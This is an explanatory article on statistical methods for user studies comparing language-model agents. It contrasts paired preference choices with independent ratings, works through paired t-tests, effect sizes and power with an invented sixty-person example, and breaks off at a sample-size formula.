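# Paired preferences and independent ratings in user studies of language models: statistical power and the meaning of small effects

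## Two ways to ask people which AI agent is better

User studies of language models are experiments that use people's judgments, rather than automated tests, to evaluate AI systems. Researchers use them to measure qualities that have no correct answer to check against, such as whether an assistant seems trustworthy or whether someone would want to use it again. Many of these studies compare two agents, often the version already in use and its proposed replacement. An agent here is any system containing a language model that a person can converse with, such as a chatbot, a voice assistant or a talking robot.

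Suppose a team has two such agents and can recruit sixty participants. It could ask them to rate how good each agent was from 1 to 7, to choose which agent they would rather use, or to do both, which takes only a few more seconds per person. Ratings and choices are different kinds of data and call for different statistical tests. With the same sixty people, the result from one question can fall just short of the usual threshold for evidence while the result from the other falls well short of it.

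### Scores, choices and study designs

An independent rating is a score a person gives to one agent on its own, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. The same person may rate several agents in turn. A paired preference is a person's choice between two agents or two responses, sometimes with a "no preference" option.

In a within-subjects design every participant tries both agents, while in a between-subjects design each participant tries only one. Ratings suit either design, but a between-subjects study cannot ask participants which agent they prefer, since none of them has tried both. A within-subjects design also helps with ratings, because some people score everything generously, and if they do so for both agents, their generosity cancels out in the difference between their two scores. But trying the first agent can affect how participants judge the second, so researchers usually balance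 the order by having half the participants start with one agent and half with the other.

Paired preferences dominate public leaderboards of language models. On Arena, the best known, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each competitor a single strength and predicts the result of any pairing from the two strengths. In the overall ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news summary of that ranking, cautions that the scores reflect users' preferences, not tested ability, and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

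More specialised leaderboards have copied the method. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 language models on data analysis, using 2,038 votes from 779 users. The users submitted their own tasks and compared two complete analyses of each.

Research on human–AI interaction still relies heavily on perception scales, which are questionnaire measures of impressions such as trust, warmth or usefulness, usually averaged over several items. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied a chatbot's manner, and participants rated it after every two interactions on seven-point scales for trust, warmth, competence, usefulness and several other impressions. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that run on language models and found a trend towards measuring people's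 subjective experience alongside their task performance.

*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) is a between-subjects study in which 312 people found an embassy on a map with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was friendly to 155 of them and curt to the other 157. Everyone then filled in a 19-item questionnaire about their satisfaction with the conversation, with possible totals from 19 to 133. The average was about 102 for the friendly version and about 96 for the curt one.

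A reader who has never seen the questionnaire cannot tell whether six points is a large difference, so researchers also report a standardised effect size. This is the difference divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean, and it does not depend on the units of the scale. Here the standard deviation was about 16.5 points, so the effect size was 6/16.5, or 0.36, which is small to moderate by the field's conventions. This describes the size of the gap relative to the variation between people. Whether the gap is large enough to matter is a separate question.

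### Three ways to collect a choice

The question "Which do you prefer?" can refer to quite different experiences, and the preference percentages that studies report do not all measure the same thing.

The simplest method is to show people two responses to the same request side by side. LMArena, now called Arena, describes this format as a tournament of anonymous comparisons. Smaller studies use it too. In *MASCOT* (2026), a project on AI companions that respond as a group, participants read a user's situation and two responses to it, with the systems' names hidden and the order random. Both texts stay in view, so participants don't have to remember much. But they are judging a piece of writing, and may learn little about what a long conversation with either system would be like.

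A second method collects a choice at each turn of a live conversation. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had paid online workers chat in the role of an assigned character. After each message, the worker saw two replies, one from each model, picked the better one and gave a reason. The chosen reply became the next line of the conversation. One worker can supply several choices this way in a few minutes. But the finished conversation mixes replies from both models, so a fault that builds up slowly, such as repetitiveness, has less chance to appear than in a conversation with a single model.

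In the third arrangement, people have two full conversations and then choose between the agents from memory. Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Should Robots Intervene?*, where 32 people prepared a patient's tray in a mock hospital storeroom, once with a robot that followed them around and kept offering help, and once with a robot that stepped in more selectively. At the end, 14 preferred the persistent robot, 15 preferred the selective one and 3 had no clear preference. This kind of choice reflects the whole encounter, including timing, interruptions and physical presence, which a transcript doesn't convey well. However, people must compare a recent memory with an older one, and the two conversations will have gone differently.

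Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, regard that last point as a serious flaw. They argue that if one model gives a brief factual answer and the other a long tutorial, the person will ask different follow-up questions, and the comparison is no longer fair. Their own study, with 23,404 participants, sent each message to both models at once and asked for a verdict after at least three turns. In *HAL* (2026), a project that trains language models to seem more human, people also talked to two chatbots side by side. This design keeps the user's side of the conversation identical, but the user has to write follow-ups that serve two conversations at once, which few people do outside an experiment.

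Another variant uses outside raters instead of the people who had the conversations. In *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), raters read two finished conversations side by side and chose between the speakers. The raters don't have to rely on memory, but Smith and colleagues point out that people may find it harder to evaluate a conversation they didn't take part in.

The wording of the question matters a good deal in any of these arrangements. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) played listeners the same customer-service line in a human actor's voice and in a synthetic one. Listeners picked the synthetic voice in 19% of trials when asked which sounded more human, and in 36% when asked which they would rather talk to. The question also affects how often people decline to choose. Petrova and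 colleagues recorded ties in 10% of judgments about the overall winner but in 65% of judgments about trust, ethics and safety. A team that counts only decisive answers would therefore keep 90% of its judgments in the first case and 35% in the second.

### The running example

The running example is an invented study in which sixty people each talk to agent A and agent B. Half talk to A first and half to B first. Each person rates both agents from 1 to 7 and then, from memory, chooses one of them.

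| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| People who chose this agent | 24 | 36 |

The two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, so people who rated A highly tended to rate B highly too, though with many exceptions. The difference in means is 0.3 points, and dividing it by the standard deviation of 1.2 gives a standardised effect size of 0.25. The preference share, the proportion of choices that favour one agent, is 60% for B. The preference margin is that share minus one half, or 0.10.

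*A Multi-Level Multimodal Dialogue System for Humanoid Robots* (Shen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) is a real study of this form. Thirty people did two mock job interviews with a humanoid robot, which ran on a new dialogue system in one interview and a simpler baseline in the other. They filled in a questionnaire after each interview and at the end chose the one they preferred. Twenty-two chose the new system and eight chose the baseline. The new system also scored higher as a training experience, and both results were statistically significant. When the difference is that large, it matters little which question the team asks, so the running example deliberately uses a less clear-cut result.

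To test whether B's lead could be an accident of who took part, the team starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference. For the ratings, the null hypothesis is that the difference between each person's two scores averages zero in the wider population. For the choices, it is that a randomly selected person is as likely to prefer A as B. The team then calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a result is significant when p is below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05.

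A paired t-test on the ratings, which tests whether the average difference between each person's two ratings is zero, gives a p-value of about 0.06. An exact binomial test on the choices gives a p-value of about 0.15. This means that a fair coin tossed sixty times would produce a 36 to 24 split or a more uneven one, in either direction, about 15% of the time.

### What the team may conclude

Neither result is significant at 0.05, but this does not show that people found the agents equally good. Lee (2026) warns in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that inconclusive preference studies often reflect too few judgments rather than equivalence between the models. A study with too few judgments has low statistical power, which is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. A common target is 80%. Derner and colleagues calculated that their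 between-subjects study would need about 64 people per group to reach this target for a standardised difference of 0.5, and 170 to 180 per group for a difference of 0.3.

The invented study falls far below that target for differences of the size it observed. If B really were 0.3 points better on average, with the same spread and correlation, a t-test on sixty people's ratings would be significant a little under half the time. If 60% of the population really preferred B, a binomial test on sixty choices would be significant only about a quarter of the time. By Lee's planning rule, a margin of 0.10 requires roughly 260 choices to reach 90% power. A team that ran this study and found no significant difference would have learned little from that result.

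The opposite mistake is to drop the choices and present the ratings as nearly significant evidence for B. A team that picks its measure after seeing both p-values is more likely to get a favourable result by chance. The two results do not contradict each other, since both lean towards B and a p of 0.06 is not meaningfully different in kind from one of 0.15. But they should not count as separate confirmations, because the same sixty people gave both after the same two conversations.

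The range of values consistent with the data is more informative. A 95% confidence interval, one standard way to express that range, runs from just below zero to about 0.6 points for the difference in ratings, and from roughly 47% to 72% for the share who prefer B. So B might be no better than A, or even slightly less popular, but it is also possible that nearly three in four people prefer it. If B costs nothing extra to deploy, the team could reasonably adopt it while admitting that the evidence is weak. If B is twice as expensive, the team would want to know whether its advantage exceeds the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter for the decision. The team should have set that figure before seeing the data.

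## How people produce a rating and how they make a choice

A person rating an agent has to turn an impression into a number, while a person choosing between two agents only has to decide which impression is better. The two tasks can introduce different errors, and the study design removes only some of them.

### What goes into a rating

A rating starts from the felt quality of the agent, meaning how good this person found it, expressed in points on the scale. Other things then alter the number. People have habits in using scales, so that some rarely go below 5 out of 7 and others rarely go above it. Their standards may drift between the first rating and the second, perhaps because they are tired or because the first agent has given them something to measure the second against. Finally, they have to round to a point on the scale. As a formula:

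rating = felt quality + scale habit + drift, rounded to a scale point

Suppose Ana and Ben both talk to agent A first and then to agent B. Both feel that A deserves 4.6 and B deserves 5.1, and both become slightly stricter by the second rating, which lowers that rating by 0.2. They differ only in that Ana is generous and adds 0.8 to every rating, while Ben is harsh and subtracts 1.0.

| | Ana | Ben |
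|---|---|---|
| Agent A before rounding | 4.6 + 0.8 = 5.4 | 4.6 − 1.0 = 3.6 |
| Agent B before rounding | 5.1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.7 | 5.1 − 1.0 − 0.2 = 3.9 |
| B minus A before rounding | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ratings given (A, B) | 5, 6 | 4, 4 |

Before rounding, the difference is 0.3 for both Ana and Ben. Subtracting one rating from the other removes each person's habit (0.8 for Ana, −1.0 for Ben) and leaves the 0.5 difference in felt quality plus the drift of −0.2. For people who start with B, the drift affects A's rating instead and shifts the difference the other way. The drift therefore averages out too if the order is balanced and it is about the same size in both groups.

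In a between-subjects design, differences in raters' habits don't cancel in this way. If Ana rated only A and Ben rated only B, A would score 5 and B would score 4, even though both raters found B better. Random assignment to large groups makes the two groups' rating habits roughly equal on average, but the remaining imbalance adds noise to the comparison.

A common complaint about ratings is that people use scales differently. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. This is a serious problem when different people rate the two agents, but much less serious when the same people rate both. In the running example, the two sets of ratings have equal spread and correlate at 0.5, so half of the variance in the ratings is common to both of a person's scores. That half includes how each person uses the scale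 and any real enthusiasm for AI agents in general. Subtracting one score from the other removes both, so the team doesn't need to know how much each contributed.

Subtraction doesn't remove every difference in how people use a scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected aesthetic judgments on a scale from 1 to 5, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Subtraction would cancel a constant shift like that. But the share of scores at the ends of the scale, 1 or 5, also ranged from 10% to 81%. Someone who mostly uses the ends may turn a modest difference in perceived quality into four points or none, so that difference will count for too much or too little in the average. Personal habits affect choices too. When the annotators compared pairs instead, some never declared a tie and one did so about a quarter of the time.

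Rounding also causes errors. Ana's ratings differ by one point and Ben's by none, though the difference was 0.3 for both before they rounded. With many participants these errors tend to average out, except near the top of the scale, where a generous rater has no room to rate the second agent higher. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 spoken conversations between Amazon customers and a chatbot called Gunrock. Customers rated how likely they would be to talk to it again, and 44% of the ratings were 5, the top score. The paper also cites internal studies by Amazon's Alexa team, in which users gave several conversations the same score but still had a clear ranking of them.

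Liang and colleagues then had two researchers compare about 400 random pairs of these conversations and say which one would make a user more likely to come back. They contradicted the customers' scores in roughly a third of pairs. The rate was 45%, close to chance, where the scores differed by one point, and 16% where they differed by four. Some of this must be because the researchers were judging conversations they hadn't taken part in. But most pairs would also have compared scores from two different customers, so this is mainly evidence about unpaired ratings, and the contradiction rate is not a good estimate for a study in which sixty people each rate both agents.

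### Thurstone's model of choice

The standard model of choice comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone observed that people are inconsistent. A person shown the same two samples of handwriting on different days may prefer one and then the other. To explain this, Thurstone proposed that the impression a sample makes varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment.

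If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then so does the difference between them. The model is then:

probability of choosing B = Φ((quality of B − quality of A) / comparison noise)

The comparison noise is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Φ(0) is 0.5, so two equally good agents each get half the choices. Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

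In the running example, B's mean rating is 0.3 points higher than A's. If that is also the difference in quality, and the comparison noise is 1.2 points, the probability of choosing B is Φ(0.3/1.2) = Φ(0.25), or about 0.60. We would then expect 36 out of sixty people to choose B, as in the example. The example's numbers were chosen to agree, and those from a real study may not. With the same difference in quality, B would get 69% of the choices if the comparison noise were 0.6 points and 55% if it were 2.4 points.

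A preference share therefore measures only the ratio of the difference to the noise. A 60% share could come from a small difference that people perceive clearly or a larger one they perceive poorly, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which.

The noise also depends on how the two impressions vary together. In Thurstone's full equation, the square of the noise is the sum of the two impressions' variances minus twice their covariance (the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations). If each impression has a standard deviation of 1.2 and they correlate at 0.5, the square is 1.44 + 1.44 − 1.44 = 1.44, so the noise is 1.2. Thurstone described two opposing influences on the correlation. A person in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, which makes the correlation positive and reduces the noise, just as a scale habit cancels when one rating is subtracted from another.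 Contrast has the opposite effect, because an unusually fine sample makes its neighbour look worse, and Thurstone's model then exaggerates the distance between them.

Thurstone first wrote the law for one observer who judges the same pair many times. Applying it to a group in which each person judges once requires the further assumption that impressions across the group also follow a bell curve. Thurstone thought this was safe in practice unless prejudices for or against some element of the samples split the group. Users of AI agents may well be split this way. If 60% of people firmly prefer chatty assistants and 40% firmly prefer terse ones, a chatty agent will win 60% of the choices, and so will an agent that everyone finds very slightly better. One choice per person isn't enough to distinguish these situations, which would call for different decisions. In the first case, the team might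 offer both agents.

The Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ranking has the same structure, with a slightly different curve, the logistic, in place of Φ.

### Why a choice is more than two ratings compared

Ratings would contain all the information that choices do if people chose by silently scoring both options and comparing the scores. Asking only for a choice would then lose information, because a person's two scores would show how much they preferred one option as well as which one they preferred.

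Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, compared scoring with paired comparison in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned each person to one of the two formats. In the scoring format, people answered each question with a number, such as the share of a box that a circle filled. In the comparing format, people saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer.

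To make the formats comparable, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of a person's consecutive answers was larger. They counted a tie as half an error. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
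| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Misspelled words in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People made fewer errors in all seven tasks when comparing than when scoring, and they took less time. The most striking case was city distances. When people estimated the distances one by one, the order of their estimates was barely more accurate than guesswork, but people who compared the distances directly were right 83% of the time. They can't have done this by making the same estimates in their heads and comparing them, and Shah and colleagues conclude that scoring and comparing are different mental processes.

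Individual habits in using the scale don't explain the gap, because each converted comparison used two answers from the same person. Someone who overestimated every distance by a fifth would still have ranked the distances correctly. The extra errors must have come from things that subtracting one answer from the other doesn't remove, such as drift, rounding and the difficulty of producing a number.

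None of these tasks involved a language model, and most had a correct answer. The tagline and search-result tasks come closest to judging an AI agent. They had no correct answer, so "error" there means how often people disagreed with one another, and some of that disagreement may reflect differences in taste. Comparing had a small advantage in both, of five percentage points for the search results and two for the taglines. With only about fifty people per format, a gap of two points is weak evidence of any difference. The circle task, where choices were three times as accurate as ratings, is a poor guide to choices between chatbots.

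Fewer errors per answer also don't guarantee a better final estimate, since a score can show how far apart two things are. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five people from each format and used their answers to estimate the true values in three of the tasks. Comparisons gave much closer estimates for the city distances and somewhat closer ones for the piano notes. For the misspelled words, where the error rates had been similar, scores did very slightly better. A later section covers how this trade-off affects the number of participants a study needs.

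The time savings may not carry over either. Tapping a thumbs-up takes less effort than estimating a distance in miles, and *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons. After someone has talked to two agents for twenty minutes, the few seconds needed to rate them or choose between them hardly matter.

The form of the question can also change which features people attend to. A review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describes an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which everyone saw the same set of products at once and had the same information. People who chose a product favoured cheaper ones, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured better, more expensive brands,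 such as a $179 Panasonic.

### Seeing two options together or one alone

A larger body of research compares joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, with separate evaluation, in which they see one at a time. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those shown the like-new dictionary were willing to pay more than those shown the torn one.

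Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so those who see only one dictionary go by its cover, since anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. People who see both can compare the numbers of entries. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is the general claim that features that are hard to judge in isolation gain weight when people see the options together.

Hsee's best evidence that preferences can reverse when a feature is hard to judge on its own comes from an experiment with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion figure of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a figure of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion means better sound, but few would have known whether 0.01% was good. Those who saw both players offered an average of $228 for the one with better sound and $204 for the one with more capacity. Those who saw only one offered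 $212 and $256 respectively, so the order reversed. Other students also learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%, which made the distortion figures easier to judge. They offered more for the player with better sound whether they saw both ($222 versus $186) or only one ($222 versus $177).

These experiments were small and used students and imaginary purchases, so it matters whether they replicate. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three related studies by Hsee (1998) with 403 people. In one of the original studies, people who saw only one of two cups of ice cream valued an overfilled cup above an underfilled cup that held more. The separate-evaluation effect appeared in all three replications. The joint-evaluation effect, in which people who see both options favour the one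 with more, was weaker than in the originals, and in one study it was too small to distinguish from zero. So there is good evidence that people who see one option rely on whatever is easy to judge, but weaker evidence that showing them both options reliably corrects this.

### Response length and choices from memory

Length is an obvious candidate for this effect in studies of language models. Someone who reads a single 250-word answer can say whether it helped, but may have no view on whether it is long. If they also see a 120-word answer, the difference is hard to miss. The evaluability hypothesis therefore predicts that length will count for more when people see two responses side by side. It doesn't predict which response people will prefer, since some want detail and others want brevity. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people's requests about length tracked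 the weight they gave to length when they judged AI responses.

Side-by-side comparison might favour longer responses for a more specific reason. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia studied how people judge a package, such as a résumé, that combines very impressive items with mildly impressive ones. Across four studies, people who saw one package tended to average the values of its items, while people who saw two tended to add them. Suppose a response makes three points that a reader would value at 8 out of 10 each, and a longer version adds two more worth 5 each. The average falls from 8 to 6.8, while the total rises from 24 to 34. A reader who averages would rate the longer version lower, and one who adds would prefer it. It is an open question whether people treat the sentences of a chatbot's answer like the lines of a résumé, but a later section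 describes a test by Smith and colleagues with models that differ in response length.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had annotators score language model responses from 1 to 7, once with each response on its own and once with both responses in view. The two sets of scores ordered the responses differently in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that annotators attend to different qualities when they see a pair. Both sets were ratings on the same scale, so the inconsistency can't come from asking for a choice instead of a rating. The figure is only a rough guide to how users would behave, because annotators in such projects are not always people and some of the inconsistencies are probably ties that appeared under one arrangement but not the other.

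Side-by-side viewing can also make a difference look more important than it will feel later. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and to rate their happiness from 1 to 9 at different levels of sales. Students who saw all the levels together predicted 3.3 for 80 copies, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Students who saw only one level predicted 7.1, 7.6 and 7.9 respectively. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the paper's experiments and reproduced this one. However, the *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications records the overall outcome as mixed. By analogy, a user might strongly prefer the more detailed of two answers shown together, but be just as content with the other if they saw only that one.

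Separate judgments are not necessarily more trustworthy than joint ones. The person who saw only the tidy dictionary lacked information that mattered. Similarly, a reader who sees two AI answers that contradict each other can notice an error they would have missed in either answer alone. Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments leave open whether either way of judging is reliable.

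Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum. They place people who see the options one after another somewhere between the two, because these people may recall the earlier option while judging the later one. The participants in the running example are in this position, since they rate each agent right after talking to it and choose only at the end. On that account, each person's first rating is a separate evaluation, apart from any comparison with other chatbots they have in mind. Their second rating is already partly a comparison with the first agent, which is one way drift can arise.

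In the final choice, people explicitly compare the two agents, but from memory. They may remember that one agent was friendlier or that it misunderstood them, but they are unlikely to remember that its answers were 40 words longer. That kind of difference is easier to notice when responses are side by side. So even if an experiment finds that people prefer longer answers when they see two responses on one screen, the team shouldn't assume that length will have the same effect on sixty people choosing from memory. The effect might be weaker because people have forgotten the difference, or it might be reversed because they remember a long conversation as tiring. To find out, the team would have to run both kinds of comparison with the same two agents.

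## The paired t-test on two sets of ratings

Each of the sixty people in the running example rated both agents. The paired t-test uses only the difference between each person's two ratings. Someone who gave A a 5 and B a 6 contributes +1, and someone who gave both a 4 contributes 0. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, points out that the test is mathematically identical to a one-sample t-test of whether these differences average zero.

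### The calculation

1. Subtract each person's rating of A from their rating of B. This gives sixty differences.
2. Average the differences. The mean is 0.3 points in B's favour.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, which is 1.2 points. That is four times the mean, so plenty of people must have rated A higher or rated both agents the same.
4. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of people. The result, 1.2/√60 = 0.155 points, is the standard error, which describes how much the mean difference would typically vary from one sample of sixty people to another.
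5. Divide the mean difference by the standard error. The result is t = 0.3/0.155, or about 1.94.

If the true average difference were zero, t would fall between −2.00 and 2.00 in 95% of studies with sixty people. The observed 1.94 is just inside that range, so p is just above 0.05, at about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval uses the same cut-off, extending 2.00 standard errors either side of the observed mean difference, from about −0.01 to 0.61 points.

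Now suppose an analyst enters the same data into a t-test for independent groups, as though 120 different people had each rated one agent.

| | Paired test | Independent-groups test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard error | 0.155 | 0.219 |
| t | 1.94 | 1.37 |
| p | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.01 to 0.61 | −0.13 to 0.73 |

The mean difference is the same, but the standard error is about 40% larger because it now includes the variation between generous and harsh raters, which subtraction had removed.

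Derrick and White, in *Comparing two samples from an individual Likert question*, measured the effect of this mistake by simulating thousands of studies in which people answered a five-point question twice. When the two answers correlated at 0.75 and there was no real difference, the independent-groups test was significant in at most 0.5% of studies with 20 or 30 pairs, when it should have been significant in about 5%. The test also missed real differences. In one setting with 20 pairs, it detected the difference 23% of the time, compared with 75% for the paired test. If the two sets of answers were negatively correlated, the mistake would instead produce too many false positives.

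### How the correlation changes the result

The standard deviation of the differences depends on how much each set of ratings varies and on how closely the two sets agree. The formula is the same as for Thurstone's comparison noise, with r standing for the correlation between the two sets:

SD of differences = √(SD_A² + SD_B² − 2 × r × SD_A × SD_B)

In the running example this is √(1.44 + 1.44 − 1.44) = 1.2. The team can measure all of these terms, unlike those in Thurstone's formula.

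When the two standard deviations are equal, the formula simplifies to:

SD of differences = SD × √(2(1 − r))

At r = 0.5 the square root is 1, so the ratings and the differences both have a standard deviation of 1.2 points in the running example. If r were 0, the differences would have a standard deviation of 1.70 points and t would be 1.37, as in the independent-groups test. If r were 0.8, the standard deviation would be 0.76 points and t would be 3.06, with p at about 0.003. With the same two means and the same sixty people, the result can therefore be clearly significant or not significant, depending on r, which many papers don't report.

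In a user study, r tends to be high when participants differ mainly in how they use the scale or in how much they like AI agents generally, and low when they disagree about which agent is better. If some people love a chatty agent and dislike a terse one while others feel the reverse, r could even be negative. *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* (2016) describes negative correlations as rare in psychology. They are probably rare in user studies too, but a team comparing two agents with opposite styles shouldn't assume r will be high.

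### Two standardised effect sizes, d_z and d_av

A paired study can standardise its mean difference in more than one way, and papers often call the result "Cohen's d" without saying which way they used. The two most useful versions are:

d_z = mean difference / SD of differences

d_av = mean difference / average SD of the two sets of ratings

For equal standard deviations, the formula for the SD of differences gives the conversion:

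d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

In the running example, d_z and d_av are equal, at 0.25, because r is 0.5. d_z is larger than d_av when r is above 0.5 and smaller when r is below it. *Mean Differences*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, compares two simulated data sets with the same means and standard deviations. d_av is 0.43 in both, but d_z is 1.24 when the correlation is 0.95 and 0.31 when it is 0.05.

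The right effect size for planning a study is d_z. The t statistic equals d_z times the square root of the number of people, so those two numbers determine the power. This is why power calculators for paired designs take d_z as an input.

d_z is a poor choice for comparing studies. The between-subjects study of friendly and curt embassy chatbots found an effect size of 0.36. If the same people had tried both versions and their scores had correlated at 0.8, the same gap in satisfaction would have given a d_z of 0.57, while d_av would still be 0.36. A reader who compared 0.36 with 0.57 might conclude that friendliness mattered more in the second study, when only the design had changed.

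Two paired studies may not have comparable d_z values either, because d_z also depends on how precisely each study measured people's impressions. *Cohen's d_z makes me dizzy when considering measurement error* (2023) works out how random error affects both effect sizes. Suppose that people's true impressions of each agent have a standard deviation of 1 point and correlate at 0.7, that B is truly 0.3 points better, and that each questionnaire item adds independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A study with one item would get a d_z of 0.19 and a d_av of 0.21. A study that averaged five items would have less error, so its d_z would be about 60% higher, at 0.30, and its d_av about 30% higher, at 0.27.

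That analysis also includes an argument for d_z. If the true d_z stays the same across studies while the correlation varies, d_z is steadier than d_av. Nobody can tell which assumption is right for ratings of AI agents without a collection of studies that report both measures.

Methodologists disagree about which version to call the effect size. Lakens cites several who argue that d_z is inflated because a correlation makes an effect easier to detect without making it larger. Dankel and Loenneke (2018) take the opposite view in *Effect Sizes for Paired Data Should Use the Change Score Variability*. They argue that sports science researchers repeatedly miscalculate effect sizes for paired data by dividing by the variability among the people in the study instead of the variability of the changes.

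Lakens considers both useful and illustrates the difference with invented ratings of two films by ten people. One film averages a point higher, and the ratings correlate at 0.73. If different people had rated each film, a random rating of the better film would have a 79% chance of being higher than a random rating of the other. For one person who has seen both, the estimated chance of preferring the better film is 93%. That estimate assumes a normal distribution; in the invented data, eight people rated the better film higher and two rated the films equally. A team that wants to know whether a user who tries both agents will rate B higher needs the within-person figure. For comparing results with other studies, d_av is the better choice, and Lakens generally recommends reporting it.

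*Effect Sizes*, a chapter in Lakens's later online textbook, keeps this advice but adds that there are good reasons to prefer raw units where possible. In *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020) also think researchers should decide whether to report a standardised difference at all. For the running example, "0.3 points on a 7-point scale" is at least as informative as "d = 0.25" and can't be mistaken for a different kind of d.

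### What to report

A complete report of the running example fits in one sentence: B's mean rating was 5.3 (SD 1.2) and A's was 5.0 (SD 1.2), r = 0.50, mean difference 0.30, 95% CI −0.01 to 0.61, t(59) = 1.94, p = 0.06, d_av = 0.25. The 59 is the degrees of freedom, the number of people minus one.

The correlation r is the item most often worth adding, because readers can use it to convert between d_z and d_av and to plan their own studies. *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* recommends always reporting it and gives a sample sentence about people who responded 19 milliseconds more slowly with their feet than with their hands. Both standard deviations are 44 milliseconds, so d_av is 0.43, a modest difference, but r is 0.953, so d_z is about 1.41. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks for the same information when researchers compare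 two language models on an automated benchmark, where each pair of scores comes from a question instead of a person.

If a paper omits r but gives the means, standard deviations, t and the number of people, a reader can calculate r from them. The standard deviation of the differences is the mean difference times √n divided by t, which here is 0.3 × 7.75/1.94, or 1.2. Substituting 1.2 into the formula for the standard deviation of the differences and solving for r gives 0.5. Rounding in the published figures makes this value approximate, particularly when the mean difference is small.

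A confidence interval for d_av is harder to calculate than one for the raw difference because the usual method depends on the population correlation, which is unknown. Fitts (2025), in *Bootstrap BCa confidence intervals for a standardized mean difference*, explains that substituting the sample's r makes the interval inaccurate, especially with fewer than 50 pairs. Some guidance from 2018 had avoided the problem by using 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom for every paired study. Fitts had shown in earlier simulations that the correct degrees of freedom fall from 2(n − 1) to n − 1 as the correlation rises from 0 to 1.

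The 2025 paper proposes a bootstrap instead. This method draws pairs at random from the data, with replacement, to form a new sample of the original size, then calculates the effect size. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the results, with a correction for bias. In simulations with normally distributed data, the intervals had close to the stated coverage with about 20 or more pairs. For the running example, dividing the interval for the raw difference by 1.2 gives a rough interval of about 0 to 0.5, which ranges from no effect to a medium one by the usual conventions.

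### How many people a study needs

For a test at the 0.05 level, the number of people that gives 80% power is approximately:

n = 7.85 / d_z² + 2

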